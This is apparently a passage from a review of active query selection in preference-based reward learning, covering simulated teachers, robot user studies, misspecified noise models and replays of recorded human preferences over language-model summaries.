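Researchers can use a simulated teacher to find out whether a selection rule works when the answers follow a known pattern, and how quickly its advantage disappears as they change that pattern. They can't use it to learn how people answer, or how often they do.

Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated labels. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, they performed similarly or slightly worse, often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Possible reasons include mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and uneven labeling rates, which concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game.

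People also did better than the simulated teacher on some tasks, because they judged something other than the programmed reward. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, whereas the game's own reward is hard to earn by random exploration. On the puzzle game Qbert, the system trained on human answers never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. None of these effects would appear in a test where the teacher answers from the same reward used to score the result.

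Errors that depend on the query matter especially for active selection. B-Pref's mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time on every pair, so choosing difficult pairs doesn't raise the error rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a teacher picks the worse clip 45% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2 but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. Uncertainty sampling favors pairs with small differences, while random sampling would include many with large ones. A selection rule can therefore beat random sampling with one simulated teacher and lose to it with another, even if both teachers make the same share of mistakes on random queries.

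The studies with few features have the opposite problem when their simulated people follow the program's own assumptions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, the answers came from the same formula that the program used to choose queries and update its belief. Information gain depends on that formula to identify the questions people can answer easily, and Bıyık and colleagues list this as a limitation. With their settings, the formula also makes the strange prediction that someone shown two identical trajectories will answer "about equal" only 46% of the time.

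The simulated results also don't account for how hard each question is to answer. A label counts the same whether the two clips are obviously different or almost indistinguishable, so a method that selects harder questions appears to require no more effort per label than one that selects easy ones. Christiano and colleagues collected human answers only with disagreement selection switched on. Their comparison with random queries used only simulated labels.

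## Studies in which real people answered the questions

Like Christiano and colleagues, many later robotics researchers compared active with random queries only in simulation. In two robotics studies, with 10 and 22 participants, people answered both actively selected and random queries. Active selection did better in both, though neither study measured how many labels it saves.

### Teaching a robot mini-golf

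Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, had people teach a Fetch robot a version of mini-golf. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each participant first gave each of the eight targets within reach a different score from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations. Participants watched two shots at a time and said which was better, and the robot used their answers to learn a reward for every combination of speed and angle.

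The study used two kinds of reward model. The linear one is a weighted sum of speed and angle. The other is a Gaussian process, which assumes only that similar shots earn similar rewards, so it can represent several good spots with bad ones between them. It also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which the program needs to compute information gain.

Each participant answered 50 questions in shuffled order, 15 for each of three methods and 5 random ones for testing. The robot then played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the participant rated it from 1 to 9.

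| Queries | Reward model | Accuracy on test answers | Rating of the final shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Gaussian process | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Random | Gaussian process | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Active | Linear | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The ranges are standard errors. Active queries combined with a Gaussian process beat both alternatives on both measures (p < 0.05) in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the methods within each person.

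The accuracy figures come from only 50 answers, since ten people each answered 5 test questions. The gap between 0.74 and 0.62 is therefore six correct predictions (37 versus 31). The ratings are better evidence because they measure what the robot does with the reward, but each person rated each method only once. All three methods also had the same budget of 15 labels, so the study measures the gain only at that budget and can't show how many random queries would have closed the gap.

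The linear model did poorly even with active queries. A linear reward rises steadily in one direction, so the model always places the best shot at an edge of the robot's range and can never rank a target in the middle first. The active queries for this model also explored only the edges. It predicted test answers no better than the Gaussian process did with random queries, and its final shots got much lower ratings. A model can predict many random comparisons correctly by learning, for example, that shots to the left are usually better, and still aim at the wrong place. The study didn't test the linear model with random queries, so it doesn't show whether active selection helped that model.

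Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues also ran simulations of driving and tossing, where active queries clearly outperformed random ones. They removed trajectories from the test set until no two were alike. In most random trajectories, the car shuffles back and forth or the robot misses the object. They warn that a test set full of these would make random queries look as good as active ones, or better. Removing them makes sense if the robot will go on to optimise the reward it has learned, because it then needs accurate rewards for unusual behaviour. The test questions in the user study were plain random pairs, so its result doesn't depend on this filtering.

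### Asking a passenger at the right moment

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) used a simulated car that queried its passenger while driving on a crowded highway. In each query, the passenger chose between two of the car's five possible actions, such as slowing down or moving one lane to the right. The researchers had already trained the car on many different preferences about speed, lanes and following distance, so it only had to infer which of these its current passenger held.

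Their method asks a question when the answer is likely to improve the car's next action by more than a set threshold. Suppose changing lanes is worth 10 to an impatient passenger and 4 to a cautious one, slowing down is worth 6 to both, and the car considers the two types of passenger equally likely. Without asking, it changes lanes, for an average value of 7. With a reliable answer, it would change lanes for the impatient passenger and slow down for the cautious one, for an average of 8, so the question is worth 1. If slowing down were worth only 3, changing lanes would be best for both passengers and the question would be worth nothing, although the car would be just as uncertain about the value of changing lanes.

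The 22 participants used a web interface and took five drives with each of three methods, in random order and without knowing which was which. With the uncertainty method, questions appeared whenever the value of the car's best action was very uncertain, and with the random method they appeared at random times. Both baselines offered a choice between the two actions the car currently rated highest, so the random method did not draw its pairs at random. The first three rows give agreement with a statement on a seven-point scale.

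| Measure | Value of the answer | Uncertainty | Random times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked at important moments | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Offered reasonable options | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Drove the way I wanted | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the previous question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

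Participants rated the new method significantly higher than the random method on all five survey statements, again by the Wilcoxon test. They rated it significantly higher than the uncertainty method only for asking at important moments. The difference in lane-keeping is small relative to its standard errors of 5 to 10 percentage points.

Most of the uncertainty method's questions repeated earlier ones, and the car strayed further from the preferred speed than it did with random timing. A likely reason, as in the example above, is that a rule based only on uncertainty will ask even when the answer can't change what the car does. Passengers still rated the uncertainty method's driving slightly higher than the random method's.

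Myers and colleagues tuned the thresholds in simulation so that all the methods would ask about equally often. The random method asked 8.8 questions on average and the new one 8.2, so the new method gave a better drive for about the same effort. The study assumes that the passenger answers immediately, which the researchers acknowledge may be unrealistic in city traffic.

Both studies had a reward with few unknowns, and simulations also favour active selection in that setting. For neural reward models, the best comparison using human answers is the six-person maze experiment, in which random selection and ensemble disagreement performed about equally well.

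### User studies without random queries

Other user studies are often cited in support of active selection but do not compare it with random sampling. In *Asking Easy Questions*, 15 people answered queries about the simulated car and the tossing robot, and 12 answered queries about a real Fetch robot. Each person got 15 queries chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order. After each query, they rated how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

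People found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several queries whose options they couldn't tell apart. The difference between the methods on this point was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005), but the researchers do not claim significance for Fetch. At the end, people saw the best trajectory under each learned reward for the car and the tossing robot, and they significantly preferred the one learned from information gain (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues give the sizes of these effects only in charts.

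These results confirm with real people that volume removal picks near-identical options. Only the simulations tested whether information-gain queries are easier to answer than random ones.

For *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, ten people aged 18 to 53 each answered 150 queries about the car and 150 about the tossing robot. A batch method chose all the queries, so the study had no comparison arm. It was meant to check that the method works when answers are noisy. The paper's comparison with random queries used simulated people who never made mistakes.

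The human answers show aspects of preferences that those simulations leave out. Most people wanted the car to drive in much the same way, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near-misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The program's estimates of these two people's preferences remained less certain, as did its estimates for some participants in the tossing task, who didn't know how to compare throws that landed between the two baskets. More queries might not reduce that uncertainty, since these people may not have had settled preferences.

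Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), covers several of these experiments and adds others, including some with lower-body exoskeletons, some with questions about how strongly a person prefers one option, and some with rankings of several options.

### When the teacher and the learner share a formula

The simulations in the mini-golf paper have the same weakness as those in *Asking Easy Questions*, because the simulated people answer by the learner's own formula. Here that formula is the probit model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry, in which the probability of preferring A is

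P(A preferred to B) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2·σ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise.

When a simulation generates answers with the same formula the learner uses to model them, information gain has an advantage it would not have with people. Its predictions of how reliably the simulated person will answer each query are wrong only where the estimated reward is wrong. Random sampling doesn't use these predictions to choose queries, so it loses less when the formula is wrong. B-Pref deliberately breaks the match with imperfect simulated teachers, but it used them mainly to compare whole algorithms.

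With real people, researchers have to guess how noisy the answers will be. Myers and colleagues chose the noise parameter β based on the scale of their rewards and how accurate they expected people to be. Their method still beat random selection, as did active selection in mini-golf, so active selection can help even when the assumed noise doesn't perfectly match people's answers. These two results are the best evidence against the concern that active selection wins only in simulations where the answers follow the assumed noise model, but they come from 32 people and tasks with very few unknowns.

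Models that can rescale their rewards are less affected by the problem. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the predicted answers as doubling β, so a neural reward model trained with β = 1 can learn smaller rewards for a noisy person and larger ones for a reliable person. A method that fixes the length of the weight vector can't do this. Rescaling corrects only the average level of noise, so it doesn't help if a person answers some kinds of question much less reliably than others.

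### How a wrong β changes the best query

A small example shows how much the choice of query depends on β. Suppose only two reward functions, R1 and R2, remain plausible, and they are equally likely. The program can show one of two pairs.

| | Pair X | Pair Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead of the first item under R1 | 1 | 4 |
| Lead of the first item under R2 | −1 | 0 |
| Information gain if β = 0.25 | 0.01 bits | 0.04 bits |
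| Information gain if β = 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Information gain if β = 5 | 0.94 bits | 0.31 bits |

If the person is reliable, pair X is much better, because R1 and R2 predict opposite answers and a single answer nearly identifies the correct one. Pair Y can never give more than 0.31 bits of information, since under R2 both answers are equally likely at any β. If the person is unreliable, pair Y is better, because a reward difference of 1 hardly affects their answers but a difference of 4 does. Pair X becomes the better choice once β exceeds about 1.45. Uncertainty sampling would choose pair X at every β, because the predictions of R1 and R2 for that pair always average to 50%.

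If the person's true β is 1 but the program assumes 5, the program chooses pair X for an expected 0.94 bits. The answer gives only 0.16 bits, and pair Y would have given 0.26. Worse, after one answer the program assigns a 99.3% probability to one reward function, when the correct figure is 73%. It then calculates that repeating pair X would give only 0.04 bits, when it would actually give 0.13. A program with a stopping rule may end the questions there, and it will have picked the wrong reward function 27% of the time. Random sampling with the same wrong β would produce the same overconfidence, but it would keep drawing informative pairs by chance.

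Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same danger in experiments and explained it mathematically. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward fits the answers as well as any other reward, whatever β the program assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability the program gives that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a pair whose rewards differ by 1, a mistake has a probability of 27% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5, so at β = 5 the program treats one mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. They recommend erring towards a low β when there is no good estimate.

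That advice is about how to interpret answers, and it was tested on randomly chosen queries. Assuming too low a β can still lead an active method to choose poor queries. In the example above, a program that assumes β = 1 for a person whose true β is 5 will ask about pair Y and get 0.31 bits of information instead of 0.94. But it will also be less sure of its conclusions than it could be, so it will keep asking questions.

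Ghosal and colleagues tested whether the program can estimate β before learning the reward. In a calibration phase, a simulated person answered according to a reward the program already knew, so any errors showed how reliable the answers were. They used four known rewards with five answers each, then had the program learn an unknown reward from five more answers in a small grid world. Learning with the fitted β was about as good as learning with the true β. It was significantly better than assuming β = 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. They report that fitting β also improved learning in a study with real people, whose mistakes did not follow the formula.

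Calibration took 20 answers, more than the 15 that each method received in mini-golf, so a fair comparison with random sampling should count the calibration answers unless one calibration serves many tasks. The researchers chose this procedure for simplicity and suggest that in practice a program could estimate β from answers about the unknown reward. Bıyık and colleagues derive a version of information gain that does much the same by treating the person's noise level as another unknown and averaging over its plausible values.

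β matters even more when the program can choose between kinds of question. Ghosal and colleagues let a program ask either for a comparison or for a demonstration, in which the person performs the task. Demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β, even when the person was equally reliable at both. A program that overestimates how well people perform the task will therefore ask for demonstrations when comparisons would teach it more.

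### When the formula itself is wrong

People also depart from Bradley–Terry in ways that no β can describe. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of bias and compared a program that was given the type of bias with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. The wrong assumption damaged the learned reward far more than the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. The program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

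β = 10 is a high value, and Ghosal's results suggest that it accounts for part of the damage. They found that a fitted β gives a workable approximation for many systematic biases, since the program then reads a biased person as a noisy one and trusts each answer less.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when a reward-learning program is wrong about which options a person could choose between. If a shopper takes the flashier of two packages because they can't judge the cheaper one on its merits, the program learns that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the learned reward moves towards the opposite of the true one. A preference query shows both options on the screen, which removes the most obvious version of this problem, but the program can still learn the wrong preference if the person misses a detail in one of the clips.

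*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the model of human behavior can cause a very large error in the reward a program learns from demonstrations. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, the researchers can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose demonstrations lead to such an error. The construction places the person's bias on precisely the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

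The second answer is a bound. It assumes that the probability of each action depends on the reward in a well-behaved way. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the average difference between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, and c says how sharply the probabilities respond to the reward. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in grid worlds and in a lunar lander game, including with a bias that they estimated from real people's demonstrations.

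The bound doesn't apply directly to preference queries. It requires every observation to be informative about the reward in all directions, but a single comparison is informative only about the trade-off it shows. Active selection adds a further complication, because D is an average over the situations in which the person acts. A model of the person could be nearly right on average over random pairs but quite wrong on close calls, which many selection rules favor.

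### Consistent people, ties and tiredness

The participants in these studies were probably more consistent than people usually are, because the researchers encouraged consistency. Mini-golf players wrote down a score for every target before they answered any questions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, participants first ranked the features of the task, such as how fast the car should go. Myers and colleagues told their participants to express consistent preferences. These steps give each person something close to a fixed reward function, which the methods assume and which makes it possible to judge the results. They also reduce the kind of noise that would hurt active selection most.

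Ties are a clear case where real answers differ from simulated ones. In the user study of *Asking Easy Questions*, forced-choice queries made people pick a trajectory even when they said they couldn't tell the two apart, so the program treated a guess as a preference. In the simulations, an "about equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. It may have helped learning for that reason, or because an "equal" answer is informative.

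Tiredness is harder to see in these designs. The mini-golf study shuffled its 50 questions, which spread any effect of tiredness evenly over the three methods. But if one method's questions are harder and more tiring, people's answers to the other methods' questions get worse too, and the comparison hides part of that method's burden. Giving each method its own session, in an order that varied between people, would expose the difference. Waiting is part of the burden too. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* reports that participants in an earlier user study of one-at-a-time selection complained about how slow it was.

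## Replays of recorded human preferences over language-model text

Testing selection methods on text with live annotators would be very expensive. Comparing four methods, each with 4,096 labels and five seeds, would require 81,920 answers, or more than three years of full-time work at five minutes per answer. Researchers therefore usually replay a data set that people have already labelled. They hide the recorded answers and treat the pairs as the candidate pool. Each method picks pairs, the program reveals only the answers to those pairs, and a reward model trains on them. Random sampling draws from the same pool. The researchers then score every reward model on recorded answers that were never in the pool.

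A replay keeps the noise of real human judgments, which simulated teachers can only imitate. It also gives every method the same answer to the same question, so differences in the annotators' mood or tiredness can't favour one method over another.

### A null result on Reddit summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran what they believed was the first such test with a fine-tuned language model. They expected selecting queries by disagreement to help because, by their reading, it had improved learning on about three quarters of Christiano and colleagues' robot and Atari tasks.

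They used a data set that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020. In each comparison, a labeller chose between two machine-written summaries of the same Reddit post. The training set has 92,858 comparisons and the test set 50,719. Another 2,284 comparisons, of news summaries, are used to test how well a reward model predicts preferences on unfamiliar text.

The reward models started as copies of one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. Each copy got a new, randomly initialised last layer before the whole network was fine-tuned. To make the copies differ more, each was trained on a random half of the labels, with every label in that half counted twice.

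For every query, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and took the one with the highest score, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three scores:

- uncertainty sampling, which favours predictions near 50%
- the variance of the predictions across the ensemble
- Thompson sampling, which picks one member of the ensemble at random and takes the comparison to which it gives the highest reward.

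None of the active query selection methods tested significantly outperformed random sampling over five seeds. The result was the same at 1,024 and 4,096 labels, on Reddit posts and on news.

The test could have missed a small gain. Even after training on all 92,858 labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the labellers on only 61.8% of the Reddit test comparisons (95% interval ±3 points), compared with 50% for random guessing. The curves for 4,096 labels had to fit between those two figures, so a one-point lead would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

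### Why the ensemble didn't help

Gleave and Irving considered three explanations. The uncertainty estimates might be poor, the selection rules might choose badly even with good estimates, or the comparisons might all be about equally informative, in which case no selection method could improve much on random sampling.

To check the estimates, they replaced the human answers with labels supplied by the predicted probabilities of a reward model trained on the full data set. Because they knew the exact chance of each answer, they could measure the ensemble's error on each pair and whether its members disagreed more where the error was larger.

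Disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly correlated with error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose to 0.36 with 42, the best value found. Even at that value, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error (0.36² ≈ 0.13).

A correlation of 0.36 helps with selection. If the estimated and true errors followed a normal distribution, choosing from 16 pairs the one with the largest estimated error would give a pair whose true error is about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.8 for a perfect estimate. But one noisy label may not do much to correct a large error.

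They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning leaves each copy close to the original, so the copies tend to agree even where they are wrong. But staying close to a good pretrained model also lets fine-tuning work with few labels. They conjecture that varying the ensemble members conflicts with learning from few labels, and suggest training several smaller language models separately or using far larger ensembles.

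Uncertainty sampling had a different problem. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers predicted with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. But the noise in the answers varied widely from pair to pair, and it was often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty, which is the part that more data can reduce. People disagree on many of the pairs with predictions near 50%.

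The check on the estimates doesn't rule out that most comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that summarisation is a narrow task and that random sampling may be a strong baseline for it. They propose estimating a ceiling for active selection by greedily choosing the examples that most improve held-out accuracy, much as Lu and colleagues later did for classification.

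### Adding diversity to information gain

Melo and colleagues replayed the same data with a method called BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), whose score adds a reward for unusual prompts to the information gain. It works as follows:

1. A frozen language model reads every prompt and summary in the pool once, and the program stores its internal representation of each.
2. An ensemble of small networks, called adapters, trains on the stored representations and the labels so far, starting from 320.
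3. The program computes the information gain of every pair in the pool from the ensemble's predictions.
4. For each prompt, it measures the distance to the 13th-nearest prompt and counts how many already chosen prompts lie within that distance.
5. It picks the pair with the highest combined score, updates the counts, and picks again until it has 320 pairs.
6. It reveals the 320 answers and retrains the adapters from scratch.

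Seventy-five rounds use 24,000 labels. The information gain stays fixed while a batch fills up. Only the counts change, and updating them takes very little computation.

The count n discourages duplicates through the diversity term, λ·[log D − ψ(n + 1)/d], in which Melo and colleagues set λ to 0.01. In the original derivation, d is the dimension of the representation, which is in the thousands. With d = 4,096, choosing one pair for a post would lower the score of the post's other pairs by about 0.0000024, too little to matter. Melo and colleagues instead tuned d, found that small values often worked better, and used 1. The first pick then lowers the score by 0.01, the second by a further 0.005 and the third by a further 0.0033.

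Even a penalty of 0.01 is small compared with the largest possible information gain, 0.69 nats (1 bit). It presumably works because thousands of pairs have almost the same information gain, so a small penalty is enough to make the next pick come from another post.

Step 4 measures distances over the whole pool because, early on, the prompts already chosen are too few to represent it well. In a direct comparison on the Reddit posts, this needed about 20% fewer labels than using only the chosen prompts.

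### Duplicate prompts in a batch

The Reddit pool has about 14,000 distinct posts, so an average post appears in six or seven comparisons, each with a different pair of summaries. If the ensemble's members disagree about one pair, they often disagree about the post's other pairs, so BALD, the plain information-gain rule, puts many of them in the same batch. The first label for a post probably resolves some of the uncertainty about its other pairs, which makes the later labels less useful.

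To show the problem, Melo and colleagues print a selected excerpt from BALD's first batch. In it, nearly 50 comparisons come from fewer than 20 posts, and one post about a couple deciding to move appears about ten times.

Random sampling seldom repeats a post within a batch, but as the run goes on it increasingly returns to posts from earlier batches. BAL-PM reached new posts much faster than either and slowed only as it ran out of them.

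The size of the gain therefore depends on the pool. If each prompt appeared in only one comparison, random sampling would never repeat a prompt, and BAL-PM would lose part of its advantage. Near-duplicate prompts might still affect the gain.

Diversity explains only part of the gain. Removing either the information gain or the diversity term made BAL-PM worse. So did replacing information gain with the entropy of the average prediction, which counts noise in the answers as uncertainty. Other ways to avoid redundant batches, such as sampling pairs with probabilities that rise with their information gain, also did worse than BAL-PM.

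### How firm the savings are

On the Reddit test set, plain information gain (BALD) again showed no benefit over random sampling, while BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels. Melo and colleagues repeated the test with larger frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Predictions improved substantially, but BALD still had no advantage over random sampling, and BAL-PM's reduction in labels stayed between 31% and 33%.

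The 68% saving on news articles was measured with a reward model trained only on Reddit labels and tested on news comparisons. BALD also beat random sampling on this test, although BAL-PM overtook it as the labels accumulated. Random sampling has less of an advantage here because its training examples no longer resemble the test comparisons. But Gleave and Irving tested on the same 2,284 news comparisons and found no significant gain, so the 68% figure warrants some caution.

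With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM also matched a reward model trained on the full 92,858. The saving over random sampling is much smaller than these figures suggest, because random sampling would not need the full set either. If the 33% saving still held at that point, random sampling would need about 36,000 labels. The match mainly indicates that the learning curve has flattened, and estimates of savings are least reliable where curves are flat.

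Melo and colleagues chose BAL-PM's λ, d and number of neighbours using a separate validation set of 33,083 labelled comparisons, more than the 24,000 labels the method uses. A new annotation project wouldn't have this set. But the same λ worked for every language model and both test sets, and values ten times larger or smaller still gave good results.

The experiments need only modest computing because the large model never has to be retrained or rerun. One experiment takes about a day on a single GPU. Processing the pool adds a few hours with a 7-billion-parameter model or about four days with the largest ones. At five minutes per answer, avoiding 8,000 labels would save about 670 hours of labeling.

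### Reconciling the two studies

The studies agree that uncertainty alone doesn't beat random sampling on the Reddit posts. They differ in most other respects.

| | Gleave and Irving | Melo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 417 million parameters, fully fine-tuned | 7 to 140 billion parameters, frozen |
| Label budget | 4,096 | 24,000 |
| Candidates for each pick | 16 at random | The whole remaining pool |
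| Measure | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood |
| Uncertainty alone, on Reddit posts | No significant gain | No gain |
| With a diversity term | Not tested | 33% fewer labels |

Melo and colleagues blame redundant batches for both the 2022 failure and BALD's. Redundancy probably explains their own BALD results better than the 2022 ones. In the 2022 work, each pick came from 16 random comparisons, so ten pairs from the same post would rarely have been available in quick succession. Weak uncertainty estimates are the more likely cause of that failure.

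Yet weak estimates can be useful. BAL-PM's adapters all sit on the same frozen model, so they have at least as much in common as the members of the fine-tuned ensemble. Their information gain still improved the results when combined with a diversity term. The simplest reading is that disagreement carries some information in both studies, but too little to beat random sampling on its own. Searching the whole pool for the highest scores makes better use of that information but also selects duplicates, which the diversity term removes.

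The measured gain also depends on the metric. Suppose 70% of people prefer summary A. A reward model that raises its prediction for A from 60% to 70% improves its log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded answer in the test. Its accuracy doesn't change, because it predicted A both times. Melo and colleagues argue that log-likelihood is the right measure for noisy preferences because it improves when a model learns how strong a preference is. But since log-likelihood can improve when accuracy doesn't, a third fewer labels for the same log-likelihood may not mean a third fewer for the same accuracy.

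BAL-PM's one-third saving in labels also doesn't show that an equally good policy would need a third fewer, because its experiments on text didn't train a policy. Melo and colleagues support the link between the reward model's likelihood and the policy's quality with a toy problem in which prompts and answers are single numbers between 0 and 1. As they added labels, the reward model's likelihood rose, and so did the win rate of a policy that used the model to choose the best of several answers. But both would rise with more labels in almost any setup. The toy problem doesn't test whether choosing labels differently, with the same number of labels, improves both by the same amount.

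### What a fixed pool can't test

A replay can choose only among pairs that people have already labeled. Gleave and Irving warn that this may understate the benefit of active selection, because newly generated pairs of summaries could be more informative than any in the pool. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) found that comparing answers to different prompts made each label significantly more useful. Recorded data sets mostly pair two answers to the same prompt, so a replay usually can't include such comparisons.

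The responses in the pool also come from older models. A policy in training generates new text every round that nobody has labelled. *ActiveDPO* (2025) fits a reward model to the recorded human preferences and uses it to label the new responses. This allows fresh queries, but the labels then come from the reward model instead of people.

Other limits of replays favour active selection. Like a simulated teacher, a replay ignores the extra time that a live annotator would probably spend on a close call. The original labellers also saw the pairs in an order that no selection method had chosen. A method that sent a live annotator a long run of difficult comparisons might get worse answers, but a replay would still return the original ones.

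### Newer data sets

There is little evidence of savings this large on newer data. The closest counterpart is Zhao and Jun's test on Anthropic's recorded human choices between chatbot answers, in which queries chosen by their greedy rule led to better predictions of held-out choices than randomly sampled queries did. Like BAL-PM, their method uses a frozen language model. But it chooses one query at a time, so it avoids redundant batches, a problem that a project with many annotators working in parallel would face.

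*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 49,635 recorded comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. The labels that the methods select come from 17 AI judges, so the study is only partly a replay. Every method also gets the same small set of human labels (32 to 512), and the test measures how well the final reward model predicts held-out human votes. The paper's own method, NAOD, is designed to choose pairs that are informative about human preferences after allowing for the judges' biases. The results are averages over all the judges, 15 combinations of budgets and 15 random splits of the data.

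| Selection method | Accuracy on human votes | Cross-entropy | Proxy regret (×1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 58.22% | 0.6727 | 4.88 |
| Entropy | 57.10% | 0.6784 | 13.42 |
| D-optimal design | 58.19% | 0.6703 | 2.45 |
| NAOD | 58.27% | 0.6699 | 1.99 |

Cross-entropy is the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.693. Proxy regret estimates how much worse a policy based on the learned reward would be than one based on a reference reward, which Du and colleagues fitted to other human votes.

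Active selection more than halved the regret but improved accuracy on human votes by only 0.05 points. The reward is a weighted sum of two features for each judge, and having so few unknowns should suit active selection. But the votes are so noisy that a clearly better estimate of the weights hardly changes the predictions. Entropy sampling did worse than random sampling on all three measures, which fits Gleave and Irving's explanation that it tends to select noisy pairs.

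Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) make a striking claim about label savings in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. They trained a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each prompt, the language model wrote five answers, and an existing reward model predicted which answer people would prefer in every pair. The prompt's score is the variance of those predictions around 50%. The score is highest when every pair has a clear winner, so selecting high-scoring prompts favors those that uncertainty sampling avoids.

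Guo and colleagues used a selection rule to rank the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, and training on the recorded pairs for the top 10% gave better results than training on all of them. On a benchmark where an AI judge compares the model's answers with reference answers, the win rate was 37.0% with a tenth of the data and 36.4% with all of it. But they didn't train on a random tenth, so we can't tell whether the rule chose well or the full data set had more pairs than the training needed. The model trained on everything peaked about two thirds of the way through training. They also describe the labels as human, although GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. Their rule needs a good reward model to choose prompts, so the labels used to train that model should count toward the total.

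Human labels also weakened the case for active selection in a related test on robot behaviour. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated labels for its main experiments and then recorded crowd labels of simulated robots. With the crowd labels, no active method outperformed its own random-sampling version, and no method predicted the labels well. The labels came from many people, but the reward models assumed a single annotator.

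## Language-model training with an AI judge in place of people

Studies that train a language model while selecting queries need a judgement on every new pair of answers, because recorded labels can't cover text the model has just written. Most of the recent ones use an AI judge. Some use a chatbot such as GPT-4, told to pick the better answer, and others use a large reward model that scores both.

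Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used an AI judge because their method generates new answers in every round and human judges were impractical for so many runs. They compared four selection methods on two tasks with nine seeds each, which took about 46,000 labels. Testing the trained models took another 295,000 judgements. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that one human preference sample costs at least $1.30. At that price, the labels and test judgements together would have cost about $440,000.

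A consistent AI judge should help active selection, since theory predicts larger savings when answers are reliable. When Muldrew and colleagues asked about the same 50 pairs twice, GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, but GPT-3.5 did so only about 60% of the time. Human labels for text usually come from many people, who often disagree, so results from experiments with an AI judge may not carry over to them.

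The studies below also use the same judge to supply the labels and to score the result. If the judge overrates long answers, the selection method that teaches the model this bias fastest gets the best score. No people answered the selected queries, so the studies can't show whether those queries take people longer to answer or lead them to make more mistakes.

### Picking two answers out of a hundred

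*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports a very large reduction in the number of labels needed. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, was kept fixed, and only a reward model on top of its internal representation learned from the labels. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers and the selection rule picked two of them for comparison. The baseline compared two ordinary answers, which is equivalent to picking two of the 100 at random. Both arms drew their prompts at random.

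The judge was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's recorded human choices. It matched about 75% of held-out human choices. To imitate disagreement among people, it drew each label at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so two labels for the same question agreed only 62% of the time on average. These labels are much noisier than GPT-4's, but the noise follows exactly the formula that the learner assumes.

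The best selection rule was double Thompson sampling, which works with an ensemble of ten small reward models:

1. Pick one of the ten models at random and take the answer it scores highest.
2. Pick a model at random again and take its highest-scoring answer. Repeat until this answer differs from the first.
3. If 30 attempts all give the same answer, choose the second answer at random.

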